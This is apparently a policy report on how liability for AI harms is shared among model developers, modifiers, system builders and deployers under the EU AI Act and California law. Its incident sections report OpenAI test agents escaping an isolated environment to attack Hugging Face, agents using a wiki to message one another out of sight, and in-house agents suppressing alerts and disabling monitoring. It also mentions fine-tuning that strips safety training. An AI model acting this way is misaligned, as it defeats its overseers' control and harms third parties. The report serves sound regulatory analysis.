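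There is a good case for this view. The same model can write poems and rank job applicants, and only the ranking needs strict safeguards. The hospital knows what nurses have to do, can compare the applicants it rejects with those it interviews, and can stop using the tool. Rules on hiring apply whatever technology an employer uses, so lawmakers do not have to define a frontier model, and a developer cannot avoid the rules by training a model with less compute.

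But a single deployer often cannot tell that something is wrong. If only ten of the hospital's 400 applicants had taken parental leave, a fair tool would still leave all ten without an interview about a third of the time, so the hospital could not distinguish bias from bad luck. A system builder that pooled results from a thousand employers could easily detect the pattern. Rules for deployers also do little about criminals who use a model to break into computer networks, since criminals will not obey the rules.

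Supporters could reply that deployers who have to answer for harm will demand better models, so pressure on uses also improves models. Developers that sell to businesses have relatively high transparency scores, which fits this argument. However, a small company that must accept a provider's standard terms has little power to demand anything. Reed and colleagues cite a related warning from a 2026 review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that it may become hard to identify who is responsible when firms delegate decisions to AI.

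The opposite view is that most duties should fall on the model developer, because its errors spread to every product built on the model. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition service that works poorly for some demographic groups. Small customers can neither retrain the model nor afford to test it thoroughly. Cobbe and colleagues also criticised the AI Act as first proposed, because it could have made a business several steps downstream responsible for training and testing that only the developer could do, and that business might have only pretended to comply.

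This is a strong argument for giving developers some duties, but not all of them. A model that invents one fact in 200 may be good enough to draft advertisements but far too unreliable to summarise patients' medication, so no single test result can show that it is safe for every use. A developer that had to answer for every use might forbid the sensitive ones in its terms, whether or not customers obeyed. Developers of open-weight models cannot control downloaded copies, and Teichmann thinks the burden shifts to those who deploy them. But the developer controlled the training data and the safety tests before release, so it can reasonably answer for those.

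It is probably best for developers to deal with faults that many products share, and for deployers to deal with risks that depend on the setting. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, likewise want the business that uses the AI to remain primarily responsible, while suppliers have duties where they shape the risk. Neither developers nor deployers are well placed to find faults like the hospital's, which came partly from the model and partly from the instructions. The system builder is the natural party to test for these faults because it has the finished product before any employer uses it.

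### Why AI agents make causes harder to trace

Testing the finished product is much harder if its parts can change from one task to the next. Reed and colleagues explain that the user of an AI agent sets a goal, and the agent decides how to reach it. It can use software tools and other companies' AI systems, and act directly, for example by making a payment.

Suppose the hospital asks an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent has another company's model summarise the CVs, uses an outside service to check qualifications, and sends out the interview invitations. A well-qualified nurse is not invited. The summary may have omitted the nurse's licence, the outside service may have returned an old record, or the agent may have misread a correct record. Each company has its own logs, and if investigators run the task again, the agent may choose different tools.

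Hidden instructions are another possible cause. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own system prompt but can see only its own. One supplier may therefore have changed the agent's behaviour without the others knowing. The model may also have changed since the task ran, and at least six of the 13 developers in the transparency index disclosed no protocol for managing versions. The agent's own account of what happened is not conclusive. Reed and colleagues warn that a model can give a plausible but false explanation of its reasoning.

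Sometimes no supplier has fallen short at all. Suppose a task needs five components, each of which works correctly 99% of the time. If their errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of success is:

0.99^5 ≈ 0.95

The system fails about 5% of the time, although every component meets a 99% standard. With 20 components, it would fail about 18% of the time.

One response is to hold a business responsible for its agent's actions, as an employer is for an employee's. Reed and colleagues object that agents are less predictable than people, and that legal responsibility usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable. But Thompson's reasoning about the oil executive also applies to a business that uses an agent. The business can also take precautions, such as limiting which tools the agent may use, recording every call it makes, and having a person approve rejections.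 The hospital can take these precautions itself, but it cannot make a supplier two steps away keep the records that an investigator would need.

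## Who is responsible for a model that is modified or never released?

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider under EU law only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission expects a change to count as significant when it takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A company that trains a model and never releases it may not be a provider at all, because a provider is someone who places a model on the market. California instead imposes duties on companies that train models, so those duties can apply to a model that only its developer's staff ever use.

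### The one-third criterion

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the company that fine-tuned it becomes its provider. The European Commission addressed this in its July 2025 guidelines by drawing on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. In the Commission's view, a modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

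Those properties are hard to measure, so the Commission added an indicative criterion. The Commission expects a significant change if the compute used for the modification exceeds a third of the original model's training compute. As with the 10^23 FLOP threshold, only computation that directly updates the parameters counts. The criterion is relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed figure would have included light changes to large models and missed heavy changes to small ones.

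If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as the cutoff instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is not.

Take a base model with 70 billion parameters whose training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A software company fine-tunes it on one billion tokens of its own documents:

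6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

That is 0.014% of the base model's compute. To pass the criterion of 10^24 FLOP, the company would have to train the model on about 2.4 trillion tokens.

| New training tokens | Compute | Share of the base model's compute | Provider if the base compute is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.014% | No | No |
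| 100 billion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 1.4% | No | Yes |
| 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 42% | Yes | Yes |

For the model in the middle row, the limit is 30 times lower when the base compute is unknown and the fallback figure applies. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause some of its customers to count as providers, so those customers have good reason to ask for the number before they start modifying the model.

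The Commission does not explain how to treat a series of modifications by different companies. If four companies in turn each add a fifth of the base model's training compute, the final model has had 80% more training compute than the original, but none of the four companies has met the criterion on its own.

It can also be unclear who modified the model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission considers control over the weights an important factor, so the developer may count as having made the change itself. The fine-tuned version would then be part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer would remain responsible for it.

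### What the modifier answers for

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own change. It can add to the existing technical documentation, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it used for that change. If it is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. In its FAQ, the European Commission describes the limit on documentation as a way to support innovation, and it expects most fine-tuning to bring no provider's duties.

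The rules are much stricter if the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission then presumes that the modified version also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. The modifier may have to assess a model whose original training it knows little about.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that it is not always clear whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply, and suggests that they settle this by contract. A contract can secure the documents a modifier needs, but it cannot change which company is responsible under the AI Act. Separate rules determine when a change makes a business the provider of a high-risk system, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines them.

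### Small changes that remove safeguards

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and very little further fine-tuning can undo this. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on a handful of examples could undo much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Even fine-tuning on a million tokens would take only about one seven-millionth of the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model above.

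Such a change falls far below the one-third criterion, but that criterion is only indicative. The change might still meet the underlying test, because removing a model's safeguards can significantly change its systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat the modifier as a provider. However, the Commission states in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they pass one third, so a modifier below that level could reasonably say it had relied on the FAQ.

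One alternative is to measure the change in behaviour directly. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, discusses comparing the capabilities of the original and modified models or their answers to individual questions. If the original refused 95% of a set of dangerous requests and the modified version refused 5%, such a comparison would show the difference. The report also explains why a threshold is hard to set. Fine-tuning a model to answer in rhyme would change nearly every answer without making it more dangerous, so regulators would have to decide which changes matter.

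If the original is not a systemic-risk model, making the modifier a provider would require them to write documentation and a copyright policy, but not to restore the safeguards. Someone who removed the safeguards to commit crimes would ignore those requirements too.

The original developer is often better placed to act than the company that modifies the model. The Commission justifies its criterion for systemic-risk models partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. The same reasoning suggests that the provider should foresee small, common modifications. A company that releases the weights of a systemic-risk model knows that people will try to strip the safeguards, and should include this in its risk assessment before release. If a model is below the systemic-risk class, neither the original developer nor the company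 that modifies it has to assess the danger.

### Cursor and Kimi

In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would meet its criterion for the time being. Within a year, an American software company had released two models that appear to exceed it easily.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding program, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026. Users soon noticed signs that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor confirmed this. One of Cursor's vice-presidents said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership,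 through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

Cursor disclosed the base model when it released Composer 2.5 in May. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own later training used 85% of the total compute. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* adds that Kimi K2 accounted for 7.5%, and Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot developed from K2, for another 7.5%.

| Model | Share from the base model | Share Cursor added | Cursor's compute relative to the base |
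|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | About 25% | About 75% | 3 times |
| Composer 2.5 | 15% | 85% | 5.7 times |

The criterion requires only a third. Cursor's figures may include computation that the Commission would leave out, such as generating practice answers during reinforcement learning. But Composer 2.5 would fall below the criterion only if less than 6% of Cursor's compute went into updating the parameters, which is unlikely.

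If Composer 2.5 is a general-purpose model, Cursor is its provider in the EU and Moonshot remains the provider of Kimi. Cursor could argue that a coding model performs too narrow a range of tasks to count as general-purpose, but that would be hard to sustain if the model can still do most of what Kimi can. Cursor offers the model only inside its own product, but this makes no difference, because a company that builds its own model into a system and puts the system on the market also places the model on the market.

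Composer 2.5 may even be a systemic-risk model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it uses 32 billion parameters per token, and Digital Applied (2026) gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

If this was 7.5% of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the 10^25 threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Moonshot's part was about 6 × 10^24, below the threshold. The estimate is rough because it relies on second-hand figures, and the shares may describe chip time instead of operations. But even if the true total were a third as large, it would still be above the threshold. There is no public list of systemic-risk models, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cursor has notified the Commission.

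### When the original developer excludes the EU

Suppose Moonshot had offered Kimi only outside the EU and had clearly prohibited its use in the EU. Moonshot would not be the model's provider, even if another company later built Kimi into a product and sold that product in the EU. The Commission would treat that other company as the provider.

This rule applies no matter how little that company changed the model. A small business that used the excluded model unchanged would become its provider, and the Commission does not limit that business's duties the way it limits those of a company that modifies a model. The business would have to document training it had not carried out and summarise data it had never seen. By contrast, a company that heavily retrained a model already on the EU market would be responsible only for its own changes.

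The result is harsh, but without the rule, nobody would be responsible in the EU for the excluded model. The rule also gives European companies a strong incentive to choose models whose developers accept EU law.

Developers may use the exclusion to avoid that law. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that the Commission does not explain how a developer must announce the exclusion, and suggests that developers may be able to use it to release models region by region. Excluding the EU in a licence may not be enough if anyone in Europe can still download the weights, because the Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the EU market.

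### Later training under California's law

California adds the compute used in later training to the original total and sets no threshold for the ratio between the two. A company's responsibility depends on whether the model has passed 10^26 operations and whether the company itself used that much compute.

Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25. In the EU, the second company becomes a provider because it added more than a third of the original amount. The finished model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold of 10^26, but neither company used that many itself. On a literal reading of California's law, neither is a frontier developer, although a single company that did the same training would be. Independent companies could therefore keep a model outside that law by dividing the training between them.

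Composer 2.5 would be below the Californian threshold on the estimate above, regardless of whose compute counts, but Cursor's next model may exceed it. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announcement describes a much larger model that the company is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much compute. That would be about 4 × 10^26 operations if the comparison is with Composer 2.5.

When partners train a model together, EU and California law differ on how to determine who is responsible. In the EU, a company that has a model developed for it and places it on the market under its own name is the provider. If a consortium releases the model, the provider is usually its coordinator. California's law depends on who trained the model and how much compute they used, so the partners might have to work out whether each of them passed the compute threshold on its own.

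### When in-house use counts as placing on the market

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The Act defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A developer can supply a model through a download, an online service, a chatbot, a phone app or a copy installed on a customer's own computers.

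The Commission treats a company as supplying a model it uses in-house if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Such use does not obviously involve supplying the model to anyone, but the Commission relies on recital 97, which exempts purely internal processes that meet neither condition.

If an AI laboratory uses an unreleased model to answer all its customer enquiries, that use is probably essential to its service. If it uses the model to rank applicants for a job in the Paris office, that use affects the applicants' rights. If researchers use the model only to test ideas for better training methods, neither condition is met, and the Act's exclusion for research may also apply.

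Coding is harder to classify. A laboratory that uses the unreleased model to write much of the code for its public chatbot could argue that the model is not essential, because its engineers could write the code themselves or use an older model. The Commission could reply that the laboratory can no longer maintain the chatbot at its current pace without the model. Neither the Act nor the guidelines define "essential".

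The Commission's reading is also open to challenge. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot extend it, and the article refers to supply. A court might conclude that the recital only confirms that some internal uses are exempt and does not bring the others within the definition. But if in-house use never counted, a company could run an entire service on a model and avoid the duties by not giving customers direct access to the model.

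In-house use leaves little public evidence, so the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. The duty to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP can apply before training ends, so the Commission might learn of some unreleased models that way. But the duty binds providers, so a company that did not intend to release its model would have grounds for not notifying.

### In-house use in American law

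SB 53 avoids this problem because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. A large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models in-house, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of its assessments of this risk, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

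A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it releases the model, so a model kept in-house may never have a public report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that a company has an incentive to assess less if it has to report only the results of its assessments and no law sets a minimum standard for them. The paper also criticises limits that some states place on sharing summaries of these assessments, since a state agency may be unable to act on a risk that the federal government could address.

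The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by applying its safety standards before in-house use as well as before release. It would also place government evaluators inside companies, where they could learn of a risky test before it started rather than from a quarterly summary afterwards. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties.

Arnold and Llerena expect in-house use to become more important. Developers are usually the first to use their own models. These models are often more capable than anything available to the public, and developers may run them with fewer safeguards. A law that applies only at release would not cover this earlier use.

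### The July 2026 incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, and the other was more powerful and had not been released. Nobody appears to have told them to attack Hugging Face. Stan describes the incident as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's live systems.

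OpenAI had trained the models, built the system around them and used it. Rules that require one company in a supply chain to inform another served no purpose here, because OpenAI already held all the information. Hugging Face was not a customer and had no chance to take precautions against the test.

| Duty | Released model | Unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| EU: assess systemic risks and report serious incidents | Applied if the model is in the systemic-risk class | Doubtful, because OpenAI had not placed it on the market |
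| California: manage and summarise catastrophic risks from in-house use | Applied if training took more than 10^26 operations | Applied on the same condition |
| California: report critical safety incidents | Probably not triggered | Probably not triggered |
| California: general law on unfair competition and public nuisance | Could apply | Could apply |

In the EU, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends largely on which model caused it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duty to report serious incidents begins when a provider places a model on the market, and that OpenAI chiefly blamed a model it had never released. The Commission's broader reading, which covers some in-house use, does not clearly extend the duty to that model, because a hacking test is neither essential to a service nor aimed at people's rights.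 However, the break-in itself might have affected people whose data Hugging Face held.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, nevertheless consider the incident reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. One argument for reportability is that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI already had duties for that model because it was selling it. The argument would be much weaker if the unreleased model had acted alone. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. The Commission could not have fined the company at that point, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

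In another incident, OpenAI's agents occupied a disused German-language wiki for two months in 2026 and wrote about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report, but The Next Web notes that no reporting deadline obviously applied, since nobody had shown any measurable harm. The deadlines in the Code of Practice start from events such as a cybersecurity breach or an injury.

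Arnold and Llerena assessed whether the Hugging Face incident was a "critical safety incident" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define the term identically. Only California's law was in force in July. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or very large losses, so only the fourth, deception of the developer, could apply. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they tried to hide this. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably does not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability on set tasks, not whether its models would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest requirement to meet is that catastrophic risk materially increased, because nobody was injured and financial damage was limited.

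They conclude that California law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Even if it did, the report would have needed little more than the date and a short summary. They propose that developers report events that are surprising, reveal advanced dangerous abilities or show that security has failed, whether or not anyone is hurt. This seems right for a law meant mainly to inform the state. Developers often cannot tell whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk without a detailed investigation, which a report is supposed to prompt.

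A later discovery comes closer to the deception category. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used in-house had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If this happened in ordinary work, it would easily meet the condition about tests, but the state would still have to show that it increased catastrophic risk.

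### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Boone and Smalley, 2026) describes claims under the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, but mentions none under SB 53.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its security. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give full details. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, repay money that people lost, give up related profits, and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation.

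OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It said it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

These general laws apply regardless of training compute or whether a company has released its model. Bonta therefore does not have to prove that the unreleased model was a frontier model, or that the incident fell into one of SB 53's four categories. But general laws contain no specific standard for testing AI, so the court may have to decide what precautions a developer should take before it tests a model's hacking ability. SB 53 largely leaves that question to each company's framework.

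## How does the EU AI Act divide duties between model providers, system builders and deployers?

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to explain the model to businesses that build on it. A business that builds a high-risk system must make it safe enough for its purpose, and a deployer must use it as instructed and watch for problems. A deployer can take on the system builder's duties, for example by using a general chatbot to decide who gets a loan. Model providers' duties already apply, but most duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028.

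### One loan tool, three companies

Suppose a software firm builds a tool that assesses applications for personal loans. The firm uses another company's general-purpose model through an online service, adds instructions and an interface, and sells the tool to a bank. The tool is a high-risk system because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes evaluating people's creditworthiness.

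Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's provider to give the software firm documentation. Annex XII sets the minimum content, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, number of parameters and maximum input size, and the type and origin of its training data. The documentation must also help the firm understand the model's limitations, but Annex XII does not specifically require the results of tests for bias or accuracy.

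The software firm has the heaviest duties. Article 16 requires it to ensure that the tool meets the Act's technical requirements and to prove that it does. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the firm must put the tool through a conformity assessment before selling it, sign an EU declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark, and register the tool. For credit tools, the firm can do the conformity assessment itself. It often needs information from the model's provider to meet the technical requirements.

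| Requirement | What the software firm can do itself | What it may need from the model's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks (Article 9) | Study how banks will use or misuse the tool | Risks already found in the model, and what the provider did about them |
| Use suitable data (Article 10) | Check any loan records it adds | Quality and bias checks on the training data |
| Keep logs (Article 12) | Record each application and result | Logs on the provider's own servers |
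| Be accurate, robust and secure (Article 15) | Test the finished tool on past applications | Known weaknesses, and updates that fix them |
| Monitor the tool after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Collect reports from banks | Warnings of changes to the model and of incidents elsewhere |

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out duties for the bank. The bank must follow the software firm's instructions and appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the tool's input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative. It must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If the bank has reason to think the tool is unsafe even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the software firm and the authorities. Under Article 27,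 the bank must also assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it.

Banks already follow strict rules on credit models, and DLA Piper (2026) describes adding the AI Act to these as a key challenge. Article 26 makes this somewhat easier by treating a bank that complies with the governance rules in financial services law as having met its monitoring duty. Other deployers may underestimate their share of the work. A practitioner writing for IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, found that many regard it as "the vendor's job".

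Suppose the tool rejects too many self-employed applicants because the model misreads irregular incomes. The software firm should have found this in testing, and the bank should have noticed it in use. But if the model is not classed as posing systemic risk and its documentation was accurate, its provider has probably not broken the Act, even though the fault began in the model and only the provider can fix the model itself.

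### Which loan tools are high-risk?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show how the Commission would apply the high-risk category. It published them for consultation on 19 May, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

| What the system does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Scores people who apply for mortgages or consumer loans | Yes |
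| Assesses people's creditworthiness and sets their interest rate in one process | Yes |
| Only sets the interest rate, using a score from another system | No |
| Assesses companies from their accounts | No |
| Detects forged documents in loan applications | No |
| Tracks the risk of default after the bank has made the loan | No |
| Assesses applicants only for premium credit cards or travel loans | No |

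The exclusion of pricing is debatable, because an interest rate that an applicant cannot afford has much the same effect as a refusal.

A lending system can still be high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that play only a minor role, such as sorting documents or preparing material for a later assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, so a tool that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

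A firm might try to avoid the rules by splitting its tool into modules. One could copy figures from payslips into a form, another could summarise the applicant's finances, and a third could recommend a decision. The payslip module might be exempt on its own. But if the modules' combined output materially influences the decision, the European Commission would treat them as one high-risk system and the payslip module would lose its exemption. The Commission would treat AI agents that work together for a high-risk purpose the same way. A module can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence individual decisions.

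This closes a loophole, but the draft leaves unclear who the provider is when three companies supply the three modules. It is probably whoever combines them and puts the resulting system into service under its own name. If the bank's IT department does this, the bank would have all the software firm's duties as well as its own.

### How another business becomes the provider

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current text of the provision, under which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

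- **Rebranding.** It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. For example, the bank might offer the loan tool to smaller banks under its own brand. The companies can agree by contract to allocate the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification.** It changes a high-risk system in a way that the original conformity assessment did not foresee, and the change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Retraining the loan tool on the bank's own records could qualify, unless the software firm had planned and assessed this.
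- **Change of purpose.** It takes a system that was not high-risk and changes its purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

No compute threshold determines whether a change to a system is a substantial modification, unlike the one-third criterion for modified models. If the bank added a single line telling the loan tool to ignore income from self-employment, that might be a substantial modification, even without any training. If so, the bank would become the provider of the system but not of the model.

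Businesses need more guidance on how these duties are divided. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised guidelines on value-chain responsibilities and substantial modification during 2026. The May draft described the value-chain guidelines as still in preparation, and they do not seem to have appeared by early December.

### A bank that judges loans with a chatbot

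Suppose the bank doesn't buy the loan tool, and its staff instead paste applications into a general chatbot and ask whether to lend. Whether the bank becomes a provider depends partly on how the chatbot's provider presents the product.

Under the European Commission's draft, high-risk uses are part of a chatbot's purpose if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. The chatbot is then a high-risk system from the start. Forbidding credit decisions in the terms of service does not exclude that use if the provider's advertisements show bankers assessing borrowers with the chatbot.

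| How the provider presents the chatbot | Who is the provider for the lending use? | Must the original provider help the bank become compliant? |
|---|---|---|
| For almost any purpose, with no consistent exclusion of high-risk uses | The chatbot's provider, and the bank is a deployer | It has the full duties of a high-risk provider itself |
| Only for a harmless purpose, such as drafting letters, but without forbidding a change to high-risk use | The bank | Yes |
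| As a general assistant, with a clear and consistent ban on high-risk uses | The bank | No |

The draft therefore gives chatbot providers a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses in all their materials. A bank that uses the chatbot for a high-risk purpose anyway takes on the most duties and gets the least help in meeting them.

It is less certain that merely using a chatbot differently modifies its purpose. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider specifies, so one could argue that the bank has only misused the chatbot. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a study for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) writes that deploying a general-purpose system in a high-risk domain would probably count as a modification. This makes sense when a bank adopts the chatbot to assess loans, but it is harder to apply to one employee who uses it secretly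 against the bank's policy.

As the provider, the bank would have to meet all the requirements in the first table. It can do some of this well. For example, it can run the chatbot on thousands of old applications, compare its advice with whether the applicants repaid, and check whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. But the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so it cannot tell how many of the applicants it turned down would have repaid. It can record its staff's questions and the chatbot's answers, but not what happens on the chatbot provider's servers.

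The bank also cannot document training data it has never seen. The Annex XII documentation is for businesses that intend to integrate a model into their own systems, which may not include a bank that only subscribes to a chatbot. Even a thorough test's results might be out of date after the provider's next update.

The bank would therefore find it very hard to sign an honest declaration of conformity. In practice, it would have to buy a tool made for lending or assess applications some other way. This is reasonable, because a lender that cannot find out whether a system treats applicants fairly should not use it to choose among them.

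### When the original provider must help

When another business becomes the provider in one of the three ways, Article 25(2) releases the original provider from that role for that system, but the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* shows that the law as first adopted described this help only in general terms. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI added a list of what the original provider must do where relevant: hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

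The original provider avoids these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a company that never wanted its product used for lending, but it is also easy to invoke, since a provider could routinely forbid high-risk uses and still collect subscriptions from banks that ignore the ban.

The draft guidelines limit this tactic somewhat. A provider that forbids use for lending in its terms but promotes that use elsewhere would itself be the provider of a high-risk system, with much heavier duties than helping the bank. But a provider that doesn't mention lending in its marketing could still use the exception, even if it suspected that many banks assessed loans with its chatbot.

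### Written agreements with suppliers

When the software firm builds the loan tool, Article 25(4) instead requires the firm and each supplier of a model, tool, service or component to specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. The Omnibus added AI models to this provision by name, although the reference to components probably already covered them.

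Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from the requirement for a written agreement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. This fits poorly with Article 53, which exempts providers of many open-source models from giving documentation to system builders. A software firm can download an open-weight model without contacting its developer, so it is unclear how the two would make a written agreement. The licence might serve as one, but open-source licences usually do not oblige the developer to provide any help.

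The CERRE study examines how information should travel when the supply chain is longer. Suppose 50 software firms each build a high-risk tool on the same agent platform, which uses models from ten developers. If every firm needed an agreement with the platform and with each developer, there would be:

50 × (1 + 10) = 550 agreements

If each firm dealt only with the platform, and the platform dealt with the developers, there would be:

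50 + 10 = 60 agreements

Article 25(4) seems to envisage direct agreements, but Schnurr recommends a chain in which each firm passes information to the next. A software firm often cannot identify everyone further up the chain, and the operator of a search engine that an agent consults may not know that it is contributing to a loan decision. However, the chain fails if any link fails. If the platform's contracts do not oblige the developers to answer its questions, the platform has nothing to pass on, and Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) barely covers those contracts.

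The study also proposes limits on what suppliers owe:

- Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have duties under Article 25(4).
- Suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses, unless their conduct shows that they knew of such a use and accepted it.
- A request should relate to a specific legal duty, and the more an input affects the system's risks, the more the software firm should be able to ask about it.

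In the lending example, the firm could reasonably ask whether the developer had tested the model for bias against older people, but it would have a much weaker case for demanding the model's weights. Schnurr suggests that suppliers publish general information, share more sensitive details under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive to a regulator or trusted third party. Suppliers should also warn customers about important changes without waiting to be asked, and customers should report incidents to their suppliers.

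These proposals would make Article 25(4) easier to apply, but allowing suppliers to rule out high-risk uses goes beyond its wording, which lacks the exception found in Article 25(2). Such an exception would suit large suppliers well. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the study support or input, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions. The study predates the final Omnibus, which named AI models in Article 25(4) but did not add the exception.

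### Complaints and supervision

A system builder that cannot get adequate documentation can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider under Article 89. This route opened in August 2026, when the Office gained its enforcement powers. The complaint must give the provider's point of contact, describe the facts, and identify the provisions the provider has allegedly broken. The software firm could complain if the model's documentation was missing or plainly inadequate, though it might hesitate to report a supplier its whole product depends on.

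The right belongs to businesses that provide systems built on a model, so the bank cannot use it while it is only a deployer, but it can complain to a national authority. These authorities generally supervise system builders and deployers, while the AI Office supervises model providers. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to certain systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model. If the model's developer also made the loan tool, the AI Office might therefore be able to examine both.

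### The timetable after the Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system |
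| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

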